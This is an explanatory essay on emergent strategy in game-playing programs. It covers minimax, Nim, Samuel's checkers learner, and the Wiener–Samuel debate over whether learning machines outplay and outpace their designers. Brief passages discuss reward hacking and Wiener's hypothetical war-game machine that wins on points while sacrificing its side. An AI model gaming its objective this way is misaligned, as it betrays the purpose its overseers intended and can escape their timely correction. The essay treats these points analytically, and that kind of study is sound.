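# Emergent strategy in games, from solitaire and chess engines to programs that learn

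## Rules, strategies and what counts as unanticipated

Emergent strategy is the appearance in a game of ways to win that nobody wrote into the rules. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, yet people have spent centuries working out how to play it well. Since about 1950, computer programs have played games too, first chess and checkers, and later backgammon, Go, poker and video games. Some of the programs' play has surprised the people who built them, and researchers have disagreed about what that surprise means for almost as long as the programs have existed. Part of the disagreement is about terms, so this section starts by defining them.

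The rules of a game fix which moves are legal, how play proceeds and how players win or score. A strategy is a way of choosing among the legal moves. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, defined it as a process for choosing a move in any given position, so even a bad process counts as a strategy. He gave two examples that follow the rules of chess, always playing the first move on a numbered list of legal moves and picking a legal move at random. Shannon played a few games against the random strategy and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves.

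A strategy is also different from a player. The game designer Frank Lantz illustrates this with the printed cards that list when a blackjack player should take another card and when to stop. The printed card is a complete strategy, but it would be odd to say that it plays blackjack. With programs that learn, researchers usually call the strategy a policy.

### Twenty-one counters

Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, open with a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

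The game can be solved by working backward from the end. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. Four is a losing position for the player to move, because every legal move leaves one, two or three. With five, six or seven, the player to move can leave the opponent with four. Eight is also a losing position, because every move leaves five, six or seven, and the same reasoning applies to 12, 16 and 20. The first player can therefore win by taking one counter to leave 20, then answering one with three, two with two and three with one. Each pair of moves removes exactly four counters, so the opponent always faces a losing position.

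The number four appears in none of the rules, but it follows from them and depends on their details. Ferguson shows that if the players may instead remove one, three or four counters, the lost piles are 0, 2, 7, 9, 14, 16 and so on, the numbers that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven. Few people would guess that from reading the rule, and the game's inventor could lose to someone who had worked it out.

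### Why the same method fails for chess

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go, with one branch for each legal move at each turn. The tree for 21 counters has 223,317 complete paths from the first move to the last counter. But only 22 different pile sizes can occur, including zero, so a person can work backwards through the whole game in a few minutes.

The general form of working backwards is called minimax. It gives each finished game a value, say +1 if you have won and −1 if you have lost. It then moves back up the tree, carrying up the largest value among the branches where it is your turn and the smallest where it is your opponent's, since your opponent will pick whatever is worst for you. Shannon's illustration has three possible moves for White and three replies to each. The worst outcomes for White after the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. In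 symbols, White picks the move *i* that achieves $\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$, where $P_{ij}$ is the position after White's move *i* and Black's reply *j*, and *f* is its value.

In principle this settles chess too, but the game tree is too large. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the size of game trees by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of the average game length in plies (a ply is one move by one player).

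| Game | Legal moves per position | Length in plies | Size of game tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | about 10³¹ |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | about 10¹²³ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | about 10³⁶⁰ |

Shannon had earlier estimated that chess has 10¹²⁰ lines of play, and that a machine examining one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Counting each position only once makes the 21-counter game manageable, but chess still has too many positions. Shannon put the number at roughly 10⁴³, and Allis thought it nearer 10⁵⁰. Checkers has about 10¹⁸, which was too many to list in 1994, but Allis suspected that searching forward from the opening position and using stored endgames might eventually solve the game, and this combination later did.

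A player who cannot see ahead to the end of the game needs another way to tell a good position from a bad one. An evaluation function is a formula, or nowadays a neural network, that estimates how good a position is without playing it out. The game of 21 counters has a perfect one, which is the remainder when the number of counters left is divided by four. So does Nim, a related game with several heaps, in which a player takes as many counters as they like from any one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play.

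Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find such a formula for chess, and proposed a rough one. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. The estimate is White's total minus Black's. Shannon offered the half and the tenth as guesses, and warned that the formula is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just captured a queen looks nine points ahead until the opponent recaptures.

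### Search, learning and self-play

A program that cannot reach the end of the game tree can search part of the way, apply its evaluation function to the positions it reaches, and carry those estimates back by minimax. The quality of this search depends on how deep it goes, how well it avoids irrelevant branches, and how good the estimates are. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched 200 million moves a second and sometimes looked more than 30 plies ahead, according to the Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Game-playing Programs* (2002). It also drew on a great deal of human knowledge, because grandmasters had helped with its evaluation function and openings.

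Shannon thought the chief weakness of the 1950 design was that the machine would never learn from its mistakes and could improve only if somebody rewrote it. In a learning program, people write a procedure that adjusts the numbers from experience, instead of setting them by hand. Logistello, a program for the board game Othello, had 1.5 million weights in its evaluation function, calculated from 11 million positions, and in 1997 it beat the human world champion in all six games of a match. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, and the procedure adjusts it to increase a numerical reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

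In self-play, a program learns without human opponents by playing against itself or its own earlier versions. One advantage is that the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned from millions of games between two copies of itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, began with no knowledge beyond the rules.

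Self-play does not always find the strategy that a game's rules imply. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested this on Nim, where the binary rule makes it possible to check every move. They built a program modelled on AlphaZero and measured how often its network could tell which side was winning. Its accuracy was 90 per cent with five heaps, a little above 60 with six, and around 50 with seven, which is no better than guessing. Given heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the five-heap program put 97.4 per cent of its initial weight on a losing move, and it did not find the winning move in more than four million simulated continuations. The winning move, which the binary rule identifies in seconds, is to take seven from the heap of nine.

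Zhou and Riis blame the network's difficulty with parity, or whether a count is odd or even, because a change of one counter flips the answer. Two further experiments support this explanation. When they replaced the network with a plain lookup table on five heaps, the program picked the right move about twice as often. When they changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the need for parity, the original network found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. I put less weight on the broader claim that difficulty with parity is a fundamental limit.

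Their network was small, with a single shared layer of 128 units, and on the demonstration page *NIM* Riis reports that a network also given the previous position can learn the game. Still, the five-heap program plays the opening perfectly but makes mistakes later, in positions it rarely encounters. A program can therefore play well from the usual start without having learned a strategy that follows from the rules and fits in a sentence.

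### Weak emergence

The word "emergent" has a long and somewhat mystical history in philosophy. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, wanted to give it a modest meaning that scientists could use. His definition applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from that rule, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step.

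Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which has no players. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads in all directions and throws off smaller patterns. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

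A weakly emergent property is therefore predictable in principle, since the simulation gives the answer. Bedau insists that the need to simulate is not due to human limitations, because even a superhumanly fast calculator would have to go through the steps. This is hard to establish in any particular case. Bedau admits to having no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and relies on empirical evidence. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts an objection by some philosophers that the definition only describes what people know. Games lend that objection some support, because people do find shortcuts. Nim with three heaps, for example, seems to require working through case by case until one learns the binary rule.

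Bedau's definition applies to a game once both players' strategies are fixed, as when two programs meet, because the rules of chess alone do not determine which moves the players choose. Dice, if there are any, count as an outside influence. The course of such a game may be weakly emergent. The winning strategy for 21 counters is not, because we can prove that it works without playing any games, by showing that the player can always answer a move so that the two add up to four. Bedau calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception" in complex systems, and most instances of it are uninteresting, so calling a strategy weakly emergent does not imply that it is deep.

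### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

People who call a program's play unanticipated may mean that its designer could not have computed it in practice. Shannon noticed, before any chess program was running, that the designer can in principle calculate the machine's move in any position, and so could play just as well, but that doing so would take far too long. He thought the machine might well be the stronger player if both had equal time. This condition is weaker than Bedau's, because it can be met even when a shortcut exists, if the designer lacks the time or skill to find it.

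They may mean instead that the strategy is written nowhere in the program. A program that solves 21 counters by minimax contains the legal moves and the winning condition but doesn't mention multiples of four, yet it leaves 20 counters every time. Its programmer could easily have predicted this on paper. Chess has richer examples. Holland (2007), in *Emergence*, points to the pin and the gambit, patterns that matter enormously to good play and that nobody can get by adding up the rules for the individual pieces. Learning blurs this meaning somewhat, because after training the strategy is in the program, but as numbers that no person wrote.

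Or they may mean that the behaviour goes against what the designer wanted. Lantz describes how an amateur can beat KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength, with a simple, repeatable trick. Reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward through behaviour the designers did not want, is another example. But unwanted behaviour can be foreseen. Shannon predicted that a machine which always made the same move in the same position would lose the same game repeatedly to anyone who had beaten it once, and he suggested adding some randomness to prevent this. So "unanticipated" on its own will mean only "not foreseen by the people who made the game or the program", without implying that the behaviour is unwanted or beyond explanation.

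Many of the disputes arise because people mean different things by the same word. When one person argues that a program's moves all follow from its code and training, and another replies that nobody could have known what those moves would be, both can be right.

Four views have lasted. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program of the 1950s learned to play better than he did, held that nothing comes out of such a machine that people did not put in. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, saw the same program as a warning that machines can outplay their designers and act too fast for anyone to correct them. Holland, who studied games as "constrained generating procedures", saw it as evidence that a few simple rules are a source of discovery, with results that can "outdistance" the designer. Others hold that games are a special case, because most of what people care about lacks the exact rules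 and clear goals that made chess attractive to Shannon.

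## Wiener's view that machines can outplay and outpace their designers

In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who also built machines, asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already allowed that a machine "might well defeat the program designer". But a machine can do that just by calculating further ahead than a person can. Ashby excluded this advantage by limiting the machine to the same few moves ahead that its designer could see, so it could win only by judging positions better.

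Eight years later Norbert Wiener argued that machines had begun to outplay the people who made them, and that this made the machines dangerous. His evidence was Samuel's checkers program. How well it supports his argument depends on how the program learned, which Ashby's question helps to examine.

### Ashby's answer and Bigelow's objections

A designer who writes a chess machine's rules for judging positions can put in only what he knows. Ashby proposed taking the rules from a random source instead. Most of these rules are useless, but the machine plays games with each one and keeps only the rules that win. The designer only has to tell a win from a loss, which any beginner can do. After enough games, the machine may have better rules than any the designer could have written.

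Ashby put this to the Macy conference of 1952, one of a series of meetings where mathematicians, engineers and psychologists developed cybernetics. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, objected that randomness adds no information. A random source contains nothing about chess, so the skill must come from somewhere else. Bigelow also said that strategy cannot be separated from analysis. This challenges the way Ashby posed the question, because if judging a position well is partly a matter of working out what follows from it, nobody can improve the judgement while holding the analysis fixed.

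Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, discussed at more length a similar complaint, that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He first pointed out that producing answers is easy. The identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols and can be encoded in 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as binary digits, they produce the identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily, so the hard part is selecting the true ones.

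Selection can happen in two stages, and the second can be much larger than the first. In Ashby's example, someone hesitates between two plumbers and settles on one, a one-bit choice. The secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit choice. Likewise, a designer can choose a test, and a machine can apply it to far more candidates than the designer could examine.

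Ashby had built a small device that worked this way, the Homeostat, from four electrical boxes that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the device kept changing its own settings until they did. It drew on about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which ones would succeed.

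Bigelow was right about the random source, but this weakens Ashby's argument less than it seems to, because the machine gets information about chess from the results of its games. The editor of Ashby's papers summarizes the 1952 argument similarly, saying that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

Wins and losses provide information slowly. Each result gives at most one bit, so finding the best of 50,000 rules takes at least 16 games, even if every game rules out half the remaining candidates. Trying the rules one by one would take about 25,000 games on average. This assumes that a good rule always wins and a bad one always loses, which is not true in chess.

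### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel, an engineer at IBM, found a way to get many more corrections out of each game. He had a checkers program running in 1952 and one that learned in 1955. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a version that chose its moves by minimax search, much as Shannon had proposed for chess. It looked at least three plies ahead, and further if a capture or an exchange was possible, but always stopped at 20 plies because it had run out of memory by then. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

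In outline, the score was a sum:

$$S = w_0P + w_1t_1 + w_2t_2 + \dots + w_{16}t_{16}$$

*P* is the machine's advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each *t* is the difference between the two sides on some other feature, such as mobility, and each *w* is a weight. Samuel fixed the piece term himself. The program picked the other 16 terms from a list of 38 he had written and set the sign and size of their weights. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms from 38, even before setting the weights, so testing random sets by counting wins would have been hopeless.

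To make the program learn, Samuel set up two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same formula for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its formula after its moves by comparing two scores. The first was the score the formula had given the position at Alpha's previous turn. The second came from looking several plies ahead from the current position, which is usually more reliable because it reveals captures that the formula alone would miss. If the second score was higher, the formula had rated the earlier position too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favour, and if it was lower, Alpha gave them less.

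The program did not change the weights directly. For each term it kept a running figure, *C*, for how well the term's sign had agreed with the direction of the correction:

$$C_N = C_{N-1} + \frac{\pm 1 - C_{N-1}}{N}$$

The sign is plus when they agree and minus when they disagree. *N* stands for the number of times the term has come up, but Samuel started it at 16 and capped it at 256. Starting at 16 keeps a new term from reaching the top after one lucky move, since a single agreement raises its *C* from 0 to only 0.06. The cap makes old evidence gradually count for less. The term with the highest *C* received the largest weight, and the other weights fell steeply, so a term with a third of the highest *C* got an eighth of the largest weight. If a term's *C* turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign.

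After each move, the program marked the term with the lowest figure. Once a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with another. When Alpha beat Beta, Beta took over Alpha's formula. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from a set of weights that no small change would improve.

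An average game lasted 68 moves, and about 20 of them led to changes in the formula. Ashby's machine would have got one result from the same game. The extra corrections came from looking ahead, so this program learned its strategy through analysis. That fits Bigelow's view that analysis and strategy are inseparable, and it means a random source would contribute very little.

It also creates a problem, because earlier and later scores can agree perfectly and still be worthless. Samuel noticed that a program could score each position by counting the squares on the checkerboard. It would get the same answer every time, never need correcting, and learn nothing about checkers. The fixed piece term prevents this by tying the score to something that changes during the game and matters for winning.

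The sign of that term determines which game the program learns to play. With the sign reversed, Samuel wrote, the program plays "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning makes it better at losing them. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. The learning procedure is the same in both cases and could not detect a minus sign typed by mistake.

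Samuel also tried a simpler method, which he called rote learning. The program stored positions from earlier games with their scores. If a stored score came from searching three plies ahead, and the program reached that position three plies into a new search, the new search effectively extended six plies ahead.

Several early attempts at this failed because the program could not tell which moves made progress toward a win. Two kings against one is nearly always a win, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move it considered led to a winning score. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each ply it was carried back, so that a quick win counted for more than a slow one. He called this a sense of direction, and it was another thing the program could not supply for itself.

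### What the program achieved

Samuel's main claim was that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than its programmer. The detailed results are more modest and rather uneven. In a first series of 28 games against Beta, Alpha started with arbitrary terms and equal weights.

| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Quality of play, by Samuel's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 won, 4 lost | extremely poor |
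| 8–14 | 6 won, 1 lost | improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 won, 2 lost | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 won, 5 lost | approaching a better-than-average player |

The wins and losses are a poor guide to progress, because Beta improved whenever it took over Alpha's formula. At least 20 different terms in the formula held the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed. Samuel judged that the program learned surprisingly fast but erratically.

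Samuel then looked for the causes. When the opponent blundered, the program often overrated Alpha's earlier position. New terms also entered the formula too often and came to dominate it on little evidence. Samuel made smaller corrections when a position turned out better than expected, brought in new terms a quarter as often, and made two other fixes. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. These results are only loosely comparable with the first series, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's formula for some of that time.

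Samuel's program only partly answers Ashby's question. The learning procedure did not change how far the program looked ahead, so its improvement from very poor to better-than-average play came from better judgement of positions. But Samuel never limited the program to his own depth of look-ahead, and few people can follow a line of captures for 20 plies. When the program beat him, it may have judged positions better than he did, or judged them worse but looked further ahead. TD-Gammon, a later backgammon program, gave a cleaner test because it looked only a very short way ahead.

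The two methods of learning also led to different styles. The program that learned by rote soon imitated master play in the opening and handled most endings well, but its middle game stayed weak, even with 53,000 positions stored. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many. The program that adjusted its weights never learned to play conventionally. It opened badly, played a good middle game, and after 28 games still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel, who wrote both programs, had not aimed for either style.

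### The game against Robert Nealey

Most people who knew of Samuel's program knew of it from a single game. The editors of an early anthology on artificial intelligence asked Samuel for the best game the program had played, and in 1962 he arranged one against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, which the program won. IBM described Nealey in its newsletter as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. The story was still circulating at Samuel's death, when McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) wrote in *Arthur Samuel* that the program had beaten the Connecticut champion, ranked fourth in the country.

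Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, re-examined the game in a 1997 book. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a long extract from it. Nealey was not yet a champion in 1962. He won the state title four years later and did not play in the leading national events.

Schaeffer also had Chinook check the moves. The game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved his last guard off the back row and gave the program a free king. Nine moves later the program made a bad mistake, described as a master stroke in the original notes, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending "without one misstep".

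In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel (1967) reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checker masters. The legend lasted anyway, and according to Schaeffer's account at the University of Alberta, when he asked in 1992 why a request for research money had failed, a Canadian official asked him whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before.

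None of this affects Wiener's argument much. He made it before the Nealey game, and it requires only that the program beat Samuel, who was no expert.

### Tactics the programmer did not foresee

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and may be both effective and dangerous as a result. He rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from it, that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Samuel defended the belief in a reply later that year.

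Wiener's argument, which he developed further in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), starts with the difference between a fixed program and one that learns. A program with fixed weights has what he called a rigid chess personality, and the same trick will beat it every time, as Shannon had also noticed. A learning program goes back over its past games and works out which weights would have favoured the positions that led to wins. It might start by weighting command of the board, mobility and number of pieces as 9:4:4 and end up at 10:3:2. It then plays differently, partly because of who its opponents were, and the old tricks may stop working.

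This part of Wiener's case rests on checkers. He reported that the programs were markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, a little longer than Samuel's own figure, and that people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in the weights. Samuel's records partly support this, since nobody could have predicted from the list of 38 terms which one would have the largest weight in the formula after 28 games, or whether that weight would be positive or negative.

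Wiener also wrongly took Samuel's defeats by his own program as proof that its tactics were unforeseen. He granted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but argued that if Samuel had explicitly foreseen all of its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. In the game of 21 counters, a programmer who tells a machine to leave a multiple of four knows every reply it will make, yet loses every game in which the machine moves first. Samuel's uncertainty about the weights is better evidence that he did not foresee his program's tactics.

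Those defeats were temporary as well. By Wiener's own account, after a day or so of play the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, until Samuel had studied and practised enough to win again. Wiener told the same story in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964). He thought the period in which the machine was winning should not be belittled, and that seems right, though the designer caught up in the only case he had.

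Wiener extrapolated cautiously from checkers to chess. He reported that friends expected master-level chess programs within 10 to 25 years, but declined to make a forecast himself. The chess machine Belle reached master level in 1983, 23 years after the paper. The same friends wrongly expected people to lose interest in chess once machines reached that level.

### Understanding that arrives too late

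Wiener accepted that people may be able, in principle, to understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. But he worried that understanding could take as long as the machine's own operation, or even years or generations, by which time the machine might have finished its task. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall head-on before he can react to what he sees. A machine that acts faster than its operators can follow poses this danger even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

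Being able to stop the machine is therefore not enough, because people also need to know when to stop it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because the brain receives no signal about where the legs are. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner can switch it off at any time, but goes bankrupt from a mass of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

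The factory is a better example of missing information than of speed, since six months is plenty of time for someone watching the warehouse. Wiener tended to treat the two as one problem, but they need different remedies. A person can deal with a slow machine by inspecting it more often, but that doesn't help when the machine acts faster than anyone can inspect it.

Nothing in the checkers work supports this part of the argument, and some of it is evidence against it. Samuel's program took half a minute over a move. It frequently printed its 12 leading terms in readable form, and Samuel could return it by hand to an earlier state if the learning went wrong. He used these records to find out why the first series had been so erratic, and he repaired the program before the second. He could understand what the machine was doing quickly enough to correct it. Wiener was extrapolating from a machine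 that people could follow to later ones that they might not be able to follow.

Wiener expected the change because, he wrote, programming a machine to find its own policy takes away the designer's effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. Samuel lost only a little of that understanding with 16 weights and a printer. The loss should grow with the number of things a program adjusts itself, and Wiener saw no definite limit to how far such machines could develop. He added that the human brain would still be better at some level for a long time.

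Wiener thought that people want such machines to be both intelligent and obedient, and that these wishes conflict. He compared this to slavery, where owners wanted slaves intelligent enough to help with the work but also completely obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This is more an analogy than an argument. Samuel's program had only the aims he had set, and it got better at checkers without becoming harder to switch off.

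### Winning on points

Wiener expected the military to use learning machines to help decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. The weapons also change too quickly for old experience to be much use. So the machine would have to learn from war games, which need a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differs from what a country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may find a policy that wins a nominal victory on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its survival.

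Wiener therefore warned more generally that when people use a machine whose action is too fast or too irrevocable for them to interfere with, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Speed matters because people can correct a badly stated purpose only if they have time to step in. Otherwise, they have to state it correctly from the start.

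Wiener illustrated the point with stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. They receive it as compensation from the factory where their son has just died in an accident. Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A program set to win a war game will sacrifice its own side if that wins the game, unless the definition of victory includes survival.

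Samuel's program gives this part of the argument limited support. With the sign of one term reversed, it would have become steadily better at losing pieces, and no amount of practice would have revealed the error. This is exactly the kind of mistake Wiener described, and Samuel had thought it through beforehand. But anyone watching the program play would have seen within a few moves that it was giving pieces away. Wiener feared mistakes that nobody sees until the end, and he had no example of a machine that had made one. His war-game machine was a prediction about a system that, as far as he knew, did not yet exist.

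Wiener argued that the mistake would be hard to spot in war. In checkers, even a child can see who has won. But nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so no expert could say whether the rules of the game were realistic. People who guessed the lowest damage could present themselves as patriots, and generals and missile companies had their own reasons to prefer low guesses. Failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, protect only against dangers that someone has already recognised.

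In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener also considered machine translation, a task with no clear rule for success. One test would be to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and an independent machine translate it back, then compare the result with the original. Wiener regarded a match as necessary but not sufficient. A pair of machines that left the English unchanged, for example, would pass every time. He preferred to keep an expert human translator as critic, at least at first, who would correct the machine as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil. Samuel had done roughly this by reading his printouts, and the method works only while the critic can keep up with the machine.

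In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel called the fears of Wiener's later years "largely unjustified". But Wiener had never proposed giving up the machines. In the U.S. News & World Report interview, he said that people needed systems to tell them what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it. A person would still make the decision, but would rely on the machine's picture of a nuclear war, which by Wiener's own reasoning nobody alive could check.

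## Samuel's view that nothing comes out that was not put in

Samuel thought Wiener was blaming machines for what people had put into them. He said so in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there, and still thought so in 1981, at 79. The idea goes back to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do.

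### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician, answered Lovelace in a paper on whether machines can think. He argued that the machines she knew had given her no reason to believe a machine could learn. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have too.

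Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected critics to say that such surprises come from a creative act in his own mind and are no credit to the machine. He answered that recognising a surprise takes the same mental act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. The book is an awkward example, because readers credit its surprises to the author, just as Samuel would have credited the machine's to the programmer.

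In his better argument, Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were so, nobody would gain anything by working out consequences. But a person can know all the rules of the 21-counter game and still lose to someone who has noticed that multiples of four matter.

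In the same paper, while answering a different objection, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a 16-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. Turing could have predicted it himself because he had the program, so his example is about people who see only a machine's behaviour. It also applies to designers once training has produced the rule, because they then have to study their own program partly by observing what it does.

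Turing compared Lovelace's machine to a piano string, which sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. But in a large enough nuclear pile, one incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine given an idea could similarly produce more ideas than it received. He had no example, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

### Samuel's answer to Wiener

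Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of the 1960 article. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in an occasional malfunction. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* keeps the words "Wiener, to the contrary" when it quotes the line.

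Samuel argued that even when a learning program seems to acquire aims of its own, its apparent intentions are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from these by following the programmer's rules. For example, he gave his checkers program the goal of being ahead in pieces. If training then gave the largest weight to mobility, the program would appear to want mobility, though Samuel had never asked for it. By his account, his learning procedure would have derived that aim from the one he set.

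This reply is strong, and it also works for more elaborate machines. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, and then to modify the way they modified them. One machine might even design a more powerful one. Samuel still insisted that no machine could do any of this until somebody had shown it how to proceed. Each change follows from an earlier rule, however many layers there are, and the first rule came from a person.

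Samuel's view depends on what "put in" means. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which it works as built but still gives a false answer. Samuel's exception covers only breakdowns, so a programmer's mistake counts as something put in. In his second series of games, for example, a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's formula. Samuel did not intend the error, but the machine ran the program as written. When he wrote of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", he treated what a programmer means and what a programmer writes as the same thing, while Wiener's warning was about the difference between them.

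Samuel ended by writing that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his colleagues were happy to accept the second option. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote early programs for proving theorems, argued that people are no more or less determinate than computers, since genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterwards. Turing had already wondered whether anyone can be sure that their original work did not simply grow out of what they had been taught.

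If Samuel's rule also applies to human will, then what he put into the program had first been put into him. Studying checkers cannot settle whether it does, but the program's behaviour would trace back to its code either way.

Newell and Simon also imagined a very large program that different people had written independently over many years, and that could change itself with experience. They thought its behaviour might eventually become rich enough to produce "effective surprise", and people would then have to call the computer creative or change their definition of creativity. No single programmer would have intended the whole program, although Samuel could still trace each instruction to somebody.

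### What the rules of a game already fix

A theorem supports Samuel's position for games like chess and checkers. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. The result holds for any finite game between two opponents with no hidden information and no element of chance. In minimax terms, every position in such a game has a fixed value.

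Every position in a finite game has a value, which can be proved by contradiction. If some position had no value, at least one of the positions a move later would have none either, since otherwise minimax would give the first position a value. The same would be true of that later position, and of the next, so some line of play would never reach a position with a value. But every line in a finite game ends, and the rules give every finished game a value.

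A program that finds a winning move has therefore discovered something that was true before anyone built it. It cannot make a lost position winning, however long it trains. This is a good reason to say that game programs discover strategies rather than create them.

The theorem is a weaker reason to credit the programmer. Whoever invented checkers fixed the value of every position by setting the rules, but knew at most a handful of those values, and Samuel knew not many more when he copied the rules into his machine. People can put things in without knowing it. The theorem also applies to people. A grandmaster who finds a new winning move hasn't changed the value of the position either, but chess players still give the grandmaster credit for the move.

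The theorem also does not explain how an imperfect program plays. Samuel's two ways of learning produced different styles of play from the same rules of checkers. To explain these styles, he needs the further premise that a program's code, its past games and any random numbers together determine its moves. That premise is true of ordinary computers, but it is a premise about computers rather than games.

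Backgammon and poker need different mathematics. In backgammon, a position has an average value over the rolls of the dice. In poker, players cannot see which position they are in. But John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss still has a value as a whole if the players may randomise.

### A queen that comes out early

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a more awkward case in a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had criticised a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the rival program's queen around the board. But nothing like "get the queen out early" was written anywhere in the rival program.

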